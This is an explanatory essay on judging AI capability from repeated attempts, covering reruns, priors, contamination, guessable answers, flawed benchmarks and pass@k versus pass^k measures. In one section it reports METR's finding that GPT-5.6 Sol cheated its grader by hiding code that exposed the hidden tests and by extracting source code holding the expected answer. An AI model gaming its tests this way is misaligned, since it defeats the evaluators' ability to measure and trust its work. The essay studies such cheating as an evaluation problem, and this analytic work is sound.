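Naskręcki divided his solution into seven steps, which lets us check the model against a real problem. The runs mostly failed at a few steps, such as the symmetry at the end. If all seven had been equally hard, a success rate of one in eleven would have meant getting each step right about 71% of the time. When a problem has one or two bottlenecks, we need a different forecast, because better performance on the easy steps would barely change the overall success rate.

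### Why reruns say little about other problems

The evaluator's calculation was for ten attempts at ten different problems, so it doesn't apply to GPT-5.4's eleven runs, which were all on the same problem.

We need a model with two levels. At the upper level, a given system's success rate varies across the problems in the class. At the lower level, each attempt at a problem succeeds with a probability equal to that problem's rate. Rerunning one problem gives us a more precise estimate of its own rate. But we want to estimate the average rate across all the problems, and a thousand reruns of one problem would still give us the rate for only one problem in the class.

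Suppose a system always solves some problems, solves others one time in ten, and never solves the rest. For the broad system, the shares are 58%, 20% and 22%. For the narrow system, they are 1%, 10% and 89%. The average solve rates are still 60% and 2%. Now the evaluator runs one problem ten times and sees one success. Only a problem that the system solves one time in ten can produce this record, so she has mostly learned what kind of problem she picked. Such problems are twice as common for the broad system, so the likelihood ratio is 2 to 1 in favour of "broad", whereas ten different problems gave 106 to 1 in favour of "narrow". Other shares would give other ratios, and if one-in-ten problems were equally common for both systems, the record would favour neither.

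Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the general mathematics. He treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an imaginary, infinite population of questions. With n questions and K attempts at each, the variance of the average score (the square of its typical error) is

(variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

More attempts at the same question reduce only the second term in the bracket. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so the variance is 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them. Even infinitely many attempts at a single question would therefore leave a typical error of 29 percentage points in an estimate of the class average. One attempt at each of three different questions gives the same typical error, and one attempt at each of four gives a smaller one.

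An evaluator who pools all the attempts and treats them as independent will therefore be too confident about new problems. Miller's remedy is the *clustered standard error*, which accounts for the fact that results from the same group tend to be correlated. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. The software library *evalci* (2026) cites this figure as if it came from repeated attempts at the same question, but Miller's clusters were questions that share a passage. The same reasoning applies to repeated attempts, but the size of the effect has to be measured separately.

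Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, did so for programming. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent LeetCode problems, under each of two prompts. On average, a model got the same result all five times on about 80% of the problems. The median correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.74, where 0 means reruns are no more alike than attempts at different problems, and 1 means they always agree. Pooling the runs gave intervals about half as wide as they should have been for new problems. Unlimited reruns could have narrowed the correct intervals by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most.

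With that correlation, we can redo the evaluator's calculation using a smooth distribution of success rates (a beta distribution) instead of three kinds of problem. If the averages are still 60% and 2%, one success in ten runs of the same problem favours "broad" by roughly 7.5 to 1. This figure is only an illustration. Zhou and colleagues used settings that keep a model's answers fairly uniform, and they warn that reruns would help more on benchmarks with more problems of middling difficulty. FrontierMath may well be such a benchmark, since a model solves many of its problems in one run and misses them in the next.

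Repeated attempts are more useful when we compare two models on the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finds that averaging over them often makes such a comparison much more sensitive. If a question is hard for both models, its difficulty largely cancels out when we subtract one score from the other, and most of the remaining noise comes from the attempts. Wang also notes that someone who only wants to solve one particular open problem, such as whether P equals NP, doesn't need more questions, because variation between problems doesn't matter to them.

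Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors, which need a fair number of clusters, also fail on small benchmarks. For those cases they fit a two-level model by Bayesian methods. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends the same approach under the name *partial pooling*. Partial pooling allows problems to differ in difficulty while still using what they have in common. It pulls each problem's estimated success rate towards the average for the class, most strongly where there are few attempts. On a benchmark where the average is 5%, a problem with one success in one attempt gets an estimate well below 100%. If the data cover only one problem, the average has to be supplied as an assumption.

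### Are the priors arbitrary?

One objection to this calculation is that the evaluator made up her starting estimate of 10%. After the single successful attempt, a sceptic who starts at 1% ends at 23%, and an enthusiast who starts at 50% ends at 97%. If the answer depends this much on the starting estimate, the calculation may only be restating people's prejudices as numbers.

Even the seemingly neutral Bayesian interval, which treats every success rate as equally likely, assumes a prior. After one success in one attempt, that prior implies a two-thirds chance of success on the next, which would be implausibly high for a benchmark on which the best earlier system had solved a few percent.

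Courts face the same difficulty with forensic evidence. Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and evidence*, accept that jurors may reasonably have different priors. Forensic experts are therefore often told to report only a likelihood ratio, which whoever decides the case combines with their own prior. The same approach works for AI results. The sceptic and the enthusiast can agree that a success on an attempt chosen in advance multiplies the odds by 30, and that a success picked from a hundred hidden attempts multiplies them by 1.15. With enough evidence, they will also agree on the conclusion. If the system solves only one of ten different problems, even the enthusiast's probability falls below 1%.

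The likelihood ratio also depends on the choice to define "broad" as a 60% success rate. If it means 30%, the ratio for a single planned success falls from 30 to 15, which changes little. But the ratio for exactly one success on ten different problems goes from 1:106 to about 1:1.4, so strong evidence against a broad ability becomes almost no evidence. Anyone who publishes a ratio should therefore say which success rates it compares.

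The counts are the safest thing to share because reporting them doesn't require a prior or a definition of "broad". Readers can use the record on Naskręcki's problem to work out a ratio for whatever hypotheses interest them, and can see that all eleven attempts were at the same problem.

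## How can a system reach a right answer without the ability the problem was meant to test?

GPT-5.4 Pro, the variant that failed on Naskręcki's problem, solved another Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, in the same month that a model first solved his, March 2026. In a preliminary analysis, Epoch AI reported that the model appeared to have found a 2011 preprint (a paper posted online before journal review), which let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author didn't know the preprint existed. Epoch does not say whether the model searched for the preprint or remembered it from training.

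The model broke no rules, because Epoch allows systems with web access to look up papers. Mathematicians also value what it did, and would credit a colleague who found a fifteen-year-old preprint that a specialist had missed and saw that it settled most of the specialist's problem. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* points out that knowledge and creativity can partly replace each other, since people who know more of the literature have less to invent. It adds that the techniques for FrontierMath problems are often in the literature without the problem writers realising it. One contributor believed that a formula his problem relied on appeared nowhere in print, but an AI model found it in slides he had written and forgotten.

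Epoch asked the Tier 4 authors for problems that test mastery of a particular technique. If the preprint supplied much of the solution, the correct answer is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 Pro has mastered the technique this problem was meant to test, and we should be less confident that it could solve a similar problem that no paper covers. The answer is better evidence that the model can find an obscure result, see that it applies and finish the calculation. That is a real research skill, but it only helps where someone has already done most of the work.

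An evaluator could test how much the preprint mattered by giving it to models that had failed on the problem. If they then solved the problem, finding the preprint was the hard part. She could also change the problem so that the preprint no longer covers it, and see whether GPT-5.4 Pro still succeeds.

A web search can find material that undermines a benchmark more than a preprint does. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of leak: search results that reveal the benchmark's name or a question's identifier, pages that give away context about the question, and pages that contain the answer. Evaluators can check a system's search records for all three. The 2011 preprint doesn't fit any of these categories, because it is a source of mathematical knowledge that existed long before the benchmark.

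### Problems the model has already seen

*Contamination* means that a model's training data included a problem, its solution or a close variant. Developers train models on enormous amounts of public text, so the training data may contain the answer to any problem that has been online for a while.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, is a well-documented case. Each task comes from a real fault in a piece of open-source software. The model reads a description of the fault and writes a repair, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, the company's own model, solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a new setting called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning,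 the model recalled that a later version of the software had added such a setting.

If nobody could work out the required answer from the question, a correct answer is reason to suspect that the system had seen it before. OpenAI tested for this by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identifier. This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much of their scores came from memory.

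With a private benchmark, evaluators can check for leaks by comparing scores on problems the developer has seen with scores on the rest. This comparison showed no sign of a leak in GPT-5.4 Pro's Tier 4 scores. On Tiers 1 to 3, Epoch AI reports 52% on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% on the rest. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the second group contains only 53 of the 290 problems, so the ten-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points. The comparison would usually miss a leak that added ten points. It also couldn't detect help from something like the 2011 preprint, because public papers can help with problems in both groups.

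When the problems are public, evaluators can compare a model's results on old problems with its results on ones that appeared after its training. *MathArena* (2025) did this with the AIME, an American high-school contest whose answers are whole numbers. Many models did better on the 2024 contest than its evaluators expected from the 2025 results, often by 10% to 20%. But contests vary in difficulty, so an old one may simply have been easier. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on problems from before its training cutoff. All the models tested did better on older problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but on some other contests the pattern was mixed or reversed.

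A model's training cutoff isn't always reliable either. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) gives the example of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which has a stated cutoff of January 2025 but came out in February 2026. Its developer could have used material from the intervening year in later stages of training, including the July 2025 physics olympiad on which the agent got its perfect score. A problem has to be newer than the model's release to be safe, and even then a version of it may have been online earlier, as happened with several problems from the 2025 AIME.

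A right answer without finished reasoning is a more specific sign of memorisation. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) examined AIME problems on which a model never finished its reasoning. The model still answered 6.6% of the older problems correctly, but none of those from 2025, which came after its training cutoff. The paper attributes the difference to partly memorised answers. That is plausible, but the difference could also be chance, because only 19 of the unfinished problems were from 2025. If the model still had a 6.6% chance of getting each one right, it would get all 19 wrong about 27% of the time.

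Evaluators can also show a model the first part of a problem and check whether it can write the rest. This can produce false alarms because the ends of problems are often predictable. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 500 older competition problems. The test flagged 31.5% of those with eight words or fewer left to complete, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25 words left. It also flagged 6.7% of 60 AIME problems that the model could not have seen in the contests themselves. Requiring an exact match removed these false alarms, but it also cut the share of older problems flagged from 22.6% to 8.8%, and some of the flags it removed may have been correct.

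### Changing the problem

The behavioural test in CAMA is also a common test for memorisation. The answer should change when the problem changes and stay the same when only the wording changes. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses this test to check models that give the right answer without writing out any reasoning. A model that has memorised a problem tends to repeat the old answer after the numbers change, and may fail if the question is reworded.

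GSM-Symbolic, by Mirzadeh and colleagues, turned school arithmetic problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers. MATH-Perturb, by Huang and colleagues, had people rewrite competition problems. ReverseMath (2026), which builds on both, gives the original answer and asks for one of the original values. If the original problem asks for the area of a room that is 6 metres by 7 metres, the new version gives the area as 42 square metres and one side as 6 metres, and asks for the other side.

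In 2025, altering a problem could greatly reduce a model's performance. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), Sun and colleagues inserted extra sentences into mathematics problems. The largest drop in performance was 51.55%, according to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026). When Sun and colleagues deleted the question itself, some models still answered it, with the same reasoning as before. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven leading models on classic logic puzzles. The models were nearly perfect on the familiar versions but did significantly worse than people on altered ones, often reciting the old solution even though it no longer fitted.

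More recent results are mixed. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) shows frontier models losing accuracy on olympiad-style problems after changes such as new names, a different setting, irrelevant information or typing errors. But it presents these as examples, so they can't be used to estimate how often such drops occur. *Reveree* (2026) tested models on reverse engineering, where they had to find a hidden string, the flag, by working out what a program does without its source code. Renaming one set of challenges and paraphrasing their descriptions didn't change any model's success rate by more than five points. Yet models could recall flags from that set given only the descriptions. They had apparently memorised some answers that they could also work out, so evidence of contamination doesn't prove that a model lacks the skill.

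A model that solves a problem only occasionally will often fail a reworded version by chance, as we saw with CAMA, so a fair comparison also reruns the original. Reveree scores each model only on challenges it has already solved. Some decline is therefore expected by chance, which makes the small changes it found more reassuring.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) notes that new numbers change a problem's mathematics as well as its wording. A calculation that was easy with the old numbers may be long with the new ones. Someone therefore has to check that the altered problem is about as hard as the original, which takes considerable work for a problem at the level of Tier 4.

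### Right answers without a proof

A problem that is new to every model can still have an answer that is easier to find than to justify. A common way to find such an answer is to calculate a few small cases, spot a pattern and extend it. On a variant of one of FrontierMath's public sample problems, Epoch AI found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think sometimes recalled the formula it needed and sometimes tried to derive it. Its attempts to derive the formula succeeded only when it guessed the general form from small cases.

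Extrapolating from small cases is risky. If you put points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, one to five points divide the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. The pattern suggests 32 for six points, but the answer is 31. FrontierMath's problems were meant to make guesses of this kind fail, though some were chosen with more care than others. In the comments on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, one contributor writes that the problems vary greatly in how guessable they are.

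*Beyond benchmark scores* (Ho, Denain and Glazer, 2025) uses the term "cheesing" for getting the right answer without all of the intended reasoning. For the study, 14 mathematicians read 29 transcripts of OpenAI's o3-mini working on FrontierMath problems, 13 of which ended in a correct answer. In one, the model got the answer by using a correct conjecture that it had made but hadn't tried to prove. Cheesing occurred in a substantial minority of the successes, but more often the model had solved the problem properly.

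Deep Think did worse on an IMO problem in which a snail has to cross a board with 2,024 rows, and hidden monsters send it back to the start. The contestant must find how many attempts the snail needs to be certain of getting across. Deep Think gave the correct answer, 3, in four of ten tries, each time with completely wrong reasoning. The problem was public before the model's training cutoff, so it may have remembered the answer, or it could have guessed such a small number.

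Models in 2025 scored much lower when evaluators required a full proof and not just the right number. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) found that three leading models had similar accuracy on final answers, but only 59.5% of the answers from one of them, OpenAI's o3, came with a valid proof. On the inequality problems in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), Grok 3 mini's score fell from 71.5% to 6.0% when graders checked its steps as well as its answers.

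Applying these discounts to current models would be a mistake. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that the gap between right answers and right reasoning is smaller for the largest and best models, which rely less on superficial patterns. There was already a sign of this in 2025. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* found it striking that o3-mini scored 32% on FrontierMath in OpenAI's tests, yet as far as its author knew, could not solve a single recent IMO problem. Later that year, models from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard at the IMO with written proofs.

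Proofs are harder to grade than numerical answers. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that one false statement in the middle can ruin a proof in which every other step looks fine. The paper examines First Proof, a test in which the mathematicians who wrote the questions also graded the answers. Few people are better placed to spot a false statement, but checking a proof takes them far longer than comparing two numbers.

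### Cheating on the grader

On programming tasks, a system can also reach the right answer by cheating, because it often works on the same computer that will grade it. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it found that the model had hidden code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

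METR was trying to measure the model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, at which the model succeeds half the time. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

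All three ways of scoring a cheating attempt have problems. Counting it as a failure underestimates the model if it could have done the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with software engineering when it actually broke into the test. Leaving it out left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The lowest estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, while the highest would put it far ahead of both.

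METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It also warns that the prompts and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate depends partly on the test. The best way to find out whether the model can do the task without cheating is probably to close the loophole and run the same task again.

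A person working with the system can also supply the missing idea, knowingly or not. When Epoch AI tested Deep Think on FrontierMath, it ruled this out by using a fixed prompt and a single turn. But one of the mathematicians Epoch hired to try the model on his own research often had long exchanges with it, which can make it hard to tell who contributed what. The same problem can arise with announced solutions of open problems.

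### When the problem itself is wrong

So far we have assumed that the answer key is correct. If it is wrong, a system that reasons correctly fails, and one that passes must have made the same mistake as the problem's author, guessed, or seen the key.

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the repair that the description didn't specify. For example, one set of tests called a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for.

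About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. A system that solved every other task would score about 84%, and progress among the best systems had slowed at around 81%, so the slowdown was partly due to flaws in the test. These flaws also make contamination worse, because a model that has memorized the original repair can reproduce the correct name.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the tests are too strict. Others check so little that incomplete repairs pass, and human reviewers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and since only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the leading model must have passed some of the broken ones.

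Errors in FrontierMath seem to have hidden more successes than they created. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and took 10% as a cautious estimate. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* records that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third. The June revision corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed five. It also changed Tier 4. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores on the new version were higher for all models, though the models ranked in a similar order. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4.

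Some errors were in the problem statements rather than the answers. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that one Tier 4 problem had been misstated, and gave the corrected version to every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. Only two configurations of GPT-5.2 solved it. Several models had also been correctly answering a public sample problem as written, but the wording did not match what its author had meant to ask.

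These corrections also weaken some of the evidence about what models can't do, such as GPT-5's thousand failed attempts at ten problems in October 2025. Epoch had chosen the ten from problems that GPT-5 had failed in every earlier run. Such problems are especially likely to have wrong answer keys, because a wrong key causes correct answers to be marked wrong every time. Some of the ten were probably faulty, and failing a problem with a wrong answer key is not evidence that GPT-5 can't solve it.

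## If a system solves a problem once, how often can it do so again?

Suppose a system solves a problem in one of ten attempts. Based on that record, someone who needs at least one success in five attempts has about an even chance of getting it. This probability is called pass@5. The record gives no evidence that the system could succeed twice in a row. The probability of two successes in two attempts is called pass^2.

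If we knew the true success rate p, pass@k would be 1 − (1−p)^k and pass^k would be p^k. In practice we know only that c of n attempts succeeded. We can estimate both chances by imagining that we draw k of the n recorded attempts at random, without drawing any of them twice:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is zero when b is larger than a. Pass@k is 1 minus the share of draws that contain only failures, and pass^k is the share that contain only successes.

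If a system solves a problem in one of ten attempts, its pass@1 is 10%. Of the 252 possible sets of five attempts, 126 leave out the success, so pass@5 is 50%. None of the 45 possible pairs of attempts contains two successes, so pass^2 is 0.

Putting the observed 10% straight into 1 − (1−p)^k gives 41% for five attempts instead of 50%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k. For example, two tosses of a fair coin have a 75% chance of producing at least one head. The shortcut gives 0% after no heads, 75% after one head and 100% after two. Weighted by how likely each result is, these estimates average 62.5%. Drawing without replacement gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which average 75%.

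An estimate that is right on average can still be imprecise. With one success in ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 0.25% to 44.5%, so pass@5 could be anything from about 1% to 95%, and pass^2 could be as high as 20%. The system may therefore be able to repeat its success even when the estimate of pass^2 is zero.

Evaluators usually average both measures over a whole benchmark, and these averages can distinguish systems that have the same ordinary score. For example, two systems could each score 50%. One solves the same half of the problems every time, so its pass@10 and pass^10 are both 50%. The other has a 50% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, so its pass@10 is 99.9% and its pass^10 is 0.1%.

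### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

In October 2025 Epoch AI did 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3, with ten times the usual token budget. Epoch meant to use the high reasoning setting, but a bug left it at medium. It also had 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web. The table shows the share of problems solved at least once, and how many percentage points each doubling of the number of runs added.

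| Runs | GPT-5 | Gain | ChatGPT Agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | | 27% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | | |

We can use the first two rows to calculate how often a solve repeats. For any problem, the chance of at least one success in two runs (pass@2) plus the chance of two successes (pass^2) equals twice the chance of success in one run (pass@1). So pass^2 is 2 × pass@1 − pass@2, or about 24% for GPT-5. When GPT-5 solved a problem in one run, it therefore had roughly an 80% chance of solving it in another. For ChatGPT Agent, the figure is about 75%.

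These are averages over all solves, most of which are of problems the model finds fairly easy. They would be much too high for a problem that had already resisted many attempts. GPT-5 Pro repeated only four of its six solves on Tier 4, and GPT-5.4 solved Naskręcki's problem in only one of eleven attempts.

GPT-5's gain from each doubling of attempts fell from 5.4 points to 1.5, which was somewhat surprising. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) had found that the share of problems solved at least once often grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Had that pattern continued, enough attempts would eventually have solved every problem.

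How much extra attempts help depends on how many problems a model solves only rarely. Doubling the attempts from 16 to 32 mostly adds problems that the model solves a few percent of the time, because it will usually have solved the easier ones already and will usually still miss the harder ones. Steady gains from further doublings therefore require many problems at each lower success rate. FrontierMath seems to have had few problems that GPT-5 could solve only once in dozens of tries.

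Epoch extrapolated the curve and guessed that GPT-5 would level off below 50%, no matter how many times it ran. Epoch checked this guess with a thousand GPT-5 attempts at ten problems that neither GPT-5 nor any other model had solved, and every attempt failed.

### What "within reach" means

Epoch then pooled all 127 of its runs, which used various models and, in some cases, other harnesses. Together they had solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%) at least once. Epoch calls such problems "within reach" of the models of the time because it thinks later models will probably solve them reliably. It considers this inference valid only because guessing almost never works on FrontierMath.

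The models had similar abilities. Epoch sorted the runs into six groups, and at least two groups solved 140 of the 165 solved problems. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other group solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, probably because it was the only one with web search.

Epoch estimated that unlimited attempts could raise the total to at most 70%. This includes 7 points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and 6 for all the other models combined. Epoch described the 6 points as an assumption made to reach a single final figure. It also allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, leaving about 20% that were probably beyond the models.

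That allowance was much too small. If about a third of the problems had fatal errors, as Epoch's later review suggested, even a flawless mathematician would have levelled off at around 67%. The 70% ceiling may therefore reflect the benchmark's errors as much as the models' limits. But those errors can't fully explain why GPT-5 alone seemed to level off below 50%, because that still leaves many sound problems it never solved.

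The failed attempts can't rule out a very small success rate, and Epoch adds that the curve might keep rising very slowly without ever reaching a limit. A problem counts as "within reach" if just one of 127 runs solved it. Those runs are pooled across all the models Epoch has tested, which aren't available as a single system, so the label doesn't mean that any one system can reliably solve the problem.

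### Recognising the right answer

A high pass@k only helps someone who can pick out the right answer. If a system succeeds once in ten attempts, five of those attempts chosen at random have a 50% chance of including the right answer, but an answer picked at random from the five still has only a 10% chance of being right.

Brown and colleagues found that repeated attempts are more useful when there is a reliable way to check the answers. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of programming tasks with automatic tests, an open model solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250. For problems without automatic tests, they tried choosing the most common answer or having another model score the answers. Both methods stopped improving after a few hundred attempts, even though the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the attempts kept growing.

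Taking the most common answer from repeated runs works when a model gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one. It would have failed on Naskręcki's problem, where two of the eleven runs submitted zero and only one submitted the correct number.

When a system rarely succeeds, picking out its right answers also requires a very accurate checker. Suppose a system is right once in a hundred attempts, and the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it will accept 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so only about half of the accepted answers are right. Making more attempts doesn't improve that proportion, because the accepted wrong answers increase as fast as the right ones. A formal proof in Lean avoids this problem almost entirely, provided that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

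Models' ratings of their own work are not yet dependable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, asked models to rate their confidence after each task. Recent models' stated confidence matches their average success rate better than earlier models' did. But on GAIA, a test of web research and other assistant work, recent models are not noticeably better than earlier ones at rating their successes above their failures, and some of the newest are worse.

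### When every attempt has to succeed

If a customer-service agent refunds the wrong order, getting the refund right on another run doesn't undo the mistake. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) therefore introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, which measures the chance that a system succeeds on all k attempts at a task. They recommend it where people need consistent service. For work such as programming, where tests can pick out a good solution, they recommend pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

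In τ-bench, the model acts as a customer service agent for a shop or an airline. It talks to a customer played by another language model, follows a written policy and uses software tools to change orders or bookings. The grader checks that the final database matches the one correct outcome and that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8, the average chance of completing the same task in all of eight attempts, was about 25%.

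That is a steep fall, though it would have been much steeper if every task had been equally hard. With a 61% chance of solving each task, GPT-4o would have solved the same task eight times in a row only 2% of the time. It must have been very reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

Later benchmarks show the same pattern. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), where agents must find answers in a large body of documents, Claude Opus 4.5 did worse on four attempts than on one, even when given the right documents. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a similar drop for its own model on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

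| Test | System | One attempt | All attempts | All attempts, if every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, shop | GPT-4o | 61% | 25% (of 8) | 2% |
| τ²-bench, shop | LOGIGEN-32B | 81.6% | 56.1% (of 4) | 44% |
| τ-Knowledge, with documents supplied | Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.7% | 26.8% (of 4) | 2.5% |

With enough runs, a model will both solve and fail a large share of tasks at least once. *Divergent Paths* (2026) ran three models 50 times each on each of 200 τ²-bench tasks. Depending on the model, 94 to 123 of the tasks had both successes and failures. The tasks had been screened with one of the three models, so these shares may not hold for the whole benchmark.

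Some of this inconsistency comes from the test. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports that about 10% of the original shop and airline tasks were invalid. In some, the simulated customer doesn't have the information needed to choose between several payment cards, so the agent has to guess. If there are two cards, even a perfect agent would guess right eight times in a row only 0.4% of the time.

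The original scoring leaves out attempts in which the model repeatedly gives an empty or malformed response. Counting these as failures lowered one small model's score on the airline tasks from 93.3% to 28.7%, but made little difference to the strongest models.

A system whose average score is close to 100% has to be consistent. Claude Fable 5 averaged 99.4% over three trials on J-tau's telephone-support tasks. Even if each failure fell on a different task, it would have completed at least 98% of the tasks in all three trials. Its 84.5% average on the shop tasks is much weaker evidence of consistency, since it could have completed anywhere from 53.5% to 84.5% of those tasks every time.

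Consistency has improved slowly across models. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. They used GAIA and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. Accuracy rose a lot, but models still often failed some of the five runs on tasks they could solve.

One consistency score for a task is (2p−1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. A problem that a system solves once in ten tries therefore scores 0.64, well above one that it solves half the time. The score suits someone who wants predictable behaviour, but it would be a poor guide to whether a system will solve a problem again. The success rate is more useful for that purpose. METR, for example, reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, as well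 as the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time.

### The same question in other words

The repeated attempts discussed so far all used identical wording. In ordinary use, people word the same problem in different ways, and a system that can solve it in only one wording has a narrower ability than its score suggests.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write several paraphrases of each question in four benchmarks and discarded those that seemed to change the meaning. They used settings that remove most of the randomness in a model's answers, so differences between answers to the same question came mainly from the wording.

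On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of questions correctly in their original wording. It answered 85.7% correctly in at least one wording, but only 58.5% in every wording. Its average over all the paraphrases was 73.7%, so the ordinary score barely reflected this instability. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, it answered 38.3% correctly in the original wording, 49.2% in at least one wording and 25.0% in every wording.

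Rewording a question could also change a wrong answer to a right one. For 44.8% of the TruthfulQA questions that GPT-4.1 originally got wrong, it answered at least one paraphrase correctly. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the relevant knowledge.

Faulty paraphrases may account for part of the gap. Human reviewers agreed with the automatic filter on 98% of a sample of TruthfulQA paraphrases. But if 2% of paraphrases are faulty, a question with eight paraphrases has about a 15% chance of having at least one faulty one. All the models in the main comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and the larger ones were generally more stable.

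*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called reliable@10, which counts a success only if a model follows the instructions in all ten versions of a prompt. GPT-5 succeeded on 95.9% of the original prompts, but on all ten versions for only 78.4% of them.

Rewording explains only part of that drop. Of the nine new versions, three are paraphrases, three add an irrelevant requirement and three change the task slightly, for example by asking for around 450 words instead of at least 400. On the original and the three paraphrases, GPT-5 passed all four 90.4% of the time.

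A model with an independent 95.9% chance of passing each version would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 reached 78.4% because its failures clustered on certain prompts, as GPT-4o's did on certain customers. The best remedy Dong and colleagues tried was to generate several responses and reject the bad ones, which again requires a way to recognise a good response.

### Does training add abilities or make them repeatable?

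Developers improve models on mathematics and programming partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This clearly raises the success rate on a single attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets the model solve problems it could never have solved before.

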